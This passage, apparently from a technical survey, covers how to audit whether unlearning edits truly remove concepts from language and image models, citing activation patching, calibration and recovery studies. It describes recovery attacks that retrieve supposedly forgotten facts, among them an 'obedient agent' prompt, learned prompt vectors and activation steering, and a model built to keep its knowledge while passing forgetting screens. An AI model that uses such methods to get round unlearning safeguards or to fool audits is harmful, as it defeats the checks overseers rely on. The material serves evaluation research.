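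In language models, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, transplant whole activations instead. They run the original and edited models on a sentence that contains the forgotten answer. Then they copy one layer's activations from the edited model into the original, at the positions that predict the answer, and measure how far the answer's log probability falls. They do the same with a model that never learned the fact. With $\Delta_l^{\text{edited}}$ and $\Delta_l^{\text{never}}$ for the two falls at layer $l$, the layer's score is

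$$r_l=\frac{\Delta_l^{\text{edited}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{never}}}$$

with any value outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end. A score of 0 means that the original model can still read the fact from the edited model's activations. A score of 1 means that it does no better than with activations from the model that never learned it. The final score averages the layers and gives more weight to those with a larger $\Delta_l^{\text{never}}$.

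An example from Lee and colleagues shows why intervention matters. A model trained to answer "I don't know" had supposedly forgotten that an author wrote historical fiction. The logit lens, which decodes each layer's activations directly into words, gave an erasure score of 0.80, so the fact looked mostly gone. Transplanting the edited model's activations into the original model gave a score of only 0.21. Lee and colleagues explain that the edit had changed the form of the information, so the logit lens's fixed decoder couldn't decode it but the original model's later layers could. Reading an attention map is also observation without intervention, and it is even less direct than the logit lens.

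Recovery tests need careful reporting too. In 48 new scenes, Shi and colleagues tried to bring back erased cats with five ways of choosing features, all at the same strength. The number of pictures in which cats returned ranged from 0 to 21, and was 8 with SAE-Audit's own method. If the audit had used only the least successful choice, the concept would have seemed to be gone. The original model passed the strict cat detector in only 21 of the 48 scenes, so an auditor should always report the original's rate beside the recovery rate.

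An auditor also needs to measure unrelated abilities, because a model that can barely answer anything will fail questions about the concept the edit targeted. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten unlearning methods for vision-language models. Gradient ascent had the best score for resisting recovery and other attacks (0.88), but it reduced the model's general usefulness score from 0.42 to 0.07.

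### How much a clean map is worth

Suppose we knew how often clean maps appear after different kinds of edit. The following numbers are invented. A clean map appears in 90 per cent of true removals and in 70 per cent of cases where the edit only suppressed the concept. Before looking at the map, the auditor thinks there's a 30 per cent chance that the edit removed the concept. After a clean map, that chance becomes

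$$\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.7\times0.7}\approx0.355$$

The map raises the auditor's estimated probability of removal from 30 per cent to about 35.5 per cent. A suspicious map would have changed the estimate more, lowering it to 12.5 per cent, because on these numbers such a map is three times as common after suppression as after removal. Ten more maps of the same model wouldn't help much, since anything that made the first one misleading would probably affect the others.

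A clean map would raise the estimate from 30 to 95 per cent only if about 2 per cent of suppressions produced one. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 150 suppressed models, none with a clean map.

An auditor has to measure the real rates on models whose status is known in advance. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 language models on facts about TOFU's invented authors, presented in various formats, and 30 on similar texts without those facts. They used AUROC to measure how well each of 12 statistics separated the two groups. A comparison of the probabilities of right and wrong answers scored 0.95, while word overlap with the right answer scored 0.79.

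Lee and colleagues tested 20 statistics with the same design. Their transplant score reached 0.97, but a measure of how similarly two models represent the texts reached only 0.65, even though it also uses the model's internals. *Open-MMUnlearning* tested 13 statistics on a vision-language model, with scores from 0.59 to 0.99. None of these three studies tested an attention statistic.

Rates measured on one kind of model may not hold for another. The membership test Min-K%++ scored 0.81 on the text models that Dorna and colleagues used and 0.59 on the vision-language model. An auditor with rates measured on Stable Diffusion's cross-attention would therefore need to check them again on FLUX.

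To calibrate attention maps, this design also needs a group of suppressed models, in which the knowledge is present but hidden. The 30 models that knew the facts were ordinary models that nobody had tried to make forget, so an auditor can't use them to measure how often a suppressed model produces a clean map. Reversible edits such as KPOP and removable adapters could supply suppressed models for images.

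Thirty models per group might not be enough to show whether a clean map is any evidence of removal. If 27 of 30 true removals and 21 of 30 suppressions gave clean maps, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would run from 73 to 98 per cent and from 51 to 85 per cent. These intervals overlap, so some doubt would remain.

### When there is no model to compare with

Hardly anyone will retrain a large image model without a concept to check one edit. A retrained model is also only one of many that training could have produced. Yang and Yeung studied both problems using small language models and made-up facts. They taught each model some facts that it would later have to forget and others that it should keep, then trained a reference model on the same material without the facts to be forgotten. They repeated this for nine models with five random seeds each, for a total of 45 settings.

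They also designed a screen that doesn't use the reference. For each fact, it computes

$$\Delta=\text{loss of the edited model}-\text{loss of the base model}$$

where the base model is the version from before any of the facts were taught. If $\Delta$ is clearly lower for the forgotten facts than for invented facts that no model ever saw, the edited model still knows something. All the questions use new wording. The screen rejected the unedited model in all 45 settings and accepted the reference in 44.

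Passing the screen doesn't prove removal. Yang and Yeung built a model that kept all its knowledge but lowered the output scores of the answers it was supposed to forget by a fixed amount. It passed the screen in 28 of 45 settings. In 12 settings it also passed their other tests that don't involve retraining, including a comparison with the reference.

A standard that a model could pass was harder to find. With fixed pass marks, even the reference passed in only 1 of 45 settings. With pass marks based on the reference's own results and on the variation between retrained models, 38 of 820 edited models passed, in 15 settings. The other 30 settings were labeled "uncertified". Of the 38 passes, 29 came from the model family whose retrained versions varied most, where the standard was most lenient. This version of the standard also requires a reference. Without one, an auditor has only a screen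 that can catch some failures.

Even the screen often can't be used. It requires a base model from before the knowledge was learned, which exists for facts added by later training but not for horses in Stable Diffusion. It also fails when a model can infer the forgotten facts from what it keeps. On TOFU, the forgotten answers were much easier for the reference than unrelated new ones, and every edited model failed the screen. An image model trained on zebras and donkeys but no horses might similarly come close to drawing a horse, so an invented word would be too strict a standard.

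The transplant test depends less on having a reference. Lee and colleagues ranked 150 edited models with and without the never-learned model, and the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.994). Without that model, the test has no scale from 0 to 1, so an auditor could still tell which of two edits went deeper, but not whether either went deep enough.

### No single audit works best

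Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of recovering knowledge from edited language models in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* Some audits change the prompt by telling the model to act as a completely obedient agent or giving it related questions with answers. Another learns vectors to append to the prompt. Their method adds noise to the vectors for a name such as "Harry Potter", records how the model's activations change, and adds the difference back while the model answers. The table shows how much of the correct answer the model gave, on a scale from 0 to 1.

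| | Original model | Edited model, no audit | Obedient agent | Related examples | Learned vectors | Changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Real people, trained to refuse | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Real people, gradient ascent | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The model trained to refuse returned to its original performance when instructed to obey. The same instruction made the model edited with gradient ascent perform worse, and changing that model's activations recovered the most knowledge. An auditor who used only one of these methods would have badly underestimated how much knowledge one of the models retained.

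Small differences between the scores don't mean much. One edited model scored 0.87 without any audit, higher than the original's 0.79, so the score partly reflects how a model words its answers. The study also didn't include a model that never learned the facts, and such a model might guess some answers from the related examples. But guessing is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.46 to 0.81 under the obedience instruction, because that instruction adds no facts.

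### A sample audit statement

Suppose an auditor examines an edit meant to stop an image model from drawing horses, and all the tests come out well. With invented figures, an accurate statement might read:

> The classifier found horses in none of the edited model's 500 pictures from ordinary prompts, compared with 96 per cent of the original model's pictures. On identical half-finished pictures, the edit lowered attention to the word "horse" by 80 per cent, while none of 19 equally large edits to other concepts lowered it by more than 15 per cent. This is good evidence that the edit changed how the model processes that word. We tried to bring horses back with learned text vectors, extra noise and directions from the original model's activations. Horses appeared in 4 of 200 pictures, compared with 150 of 200 from a model that we knew still held the concept. We did not test light retraining,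 and we had no comparable model trained without horses. We conclude that the edit suppresses horses under ordinary prompts and that the model largely resisted these recovery tests. We cannot say whether the edit removed the concept, and the attention results do not change that.
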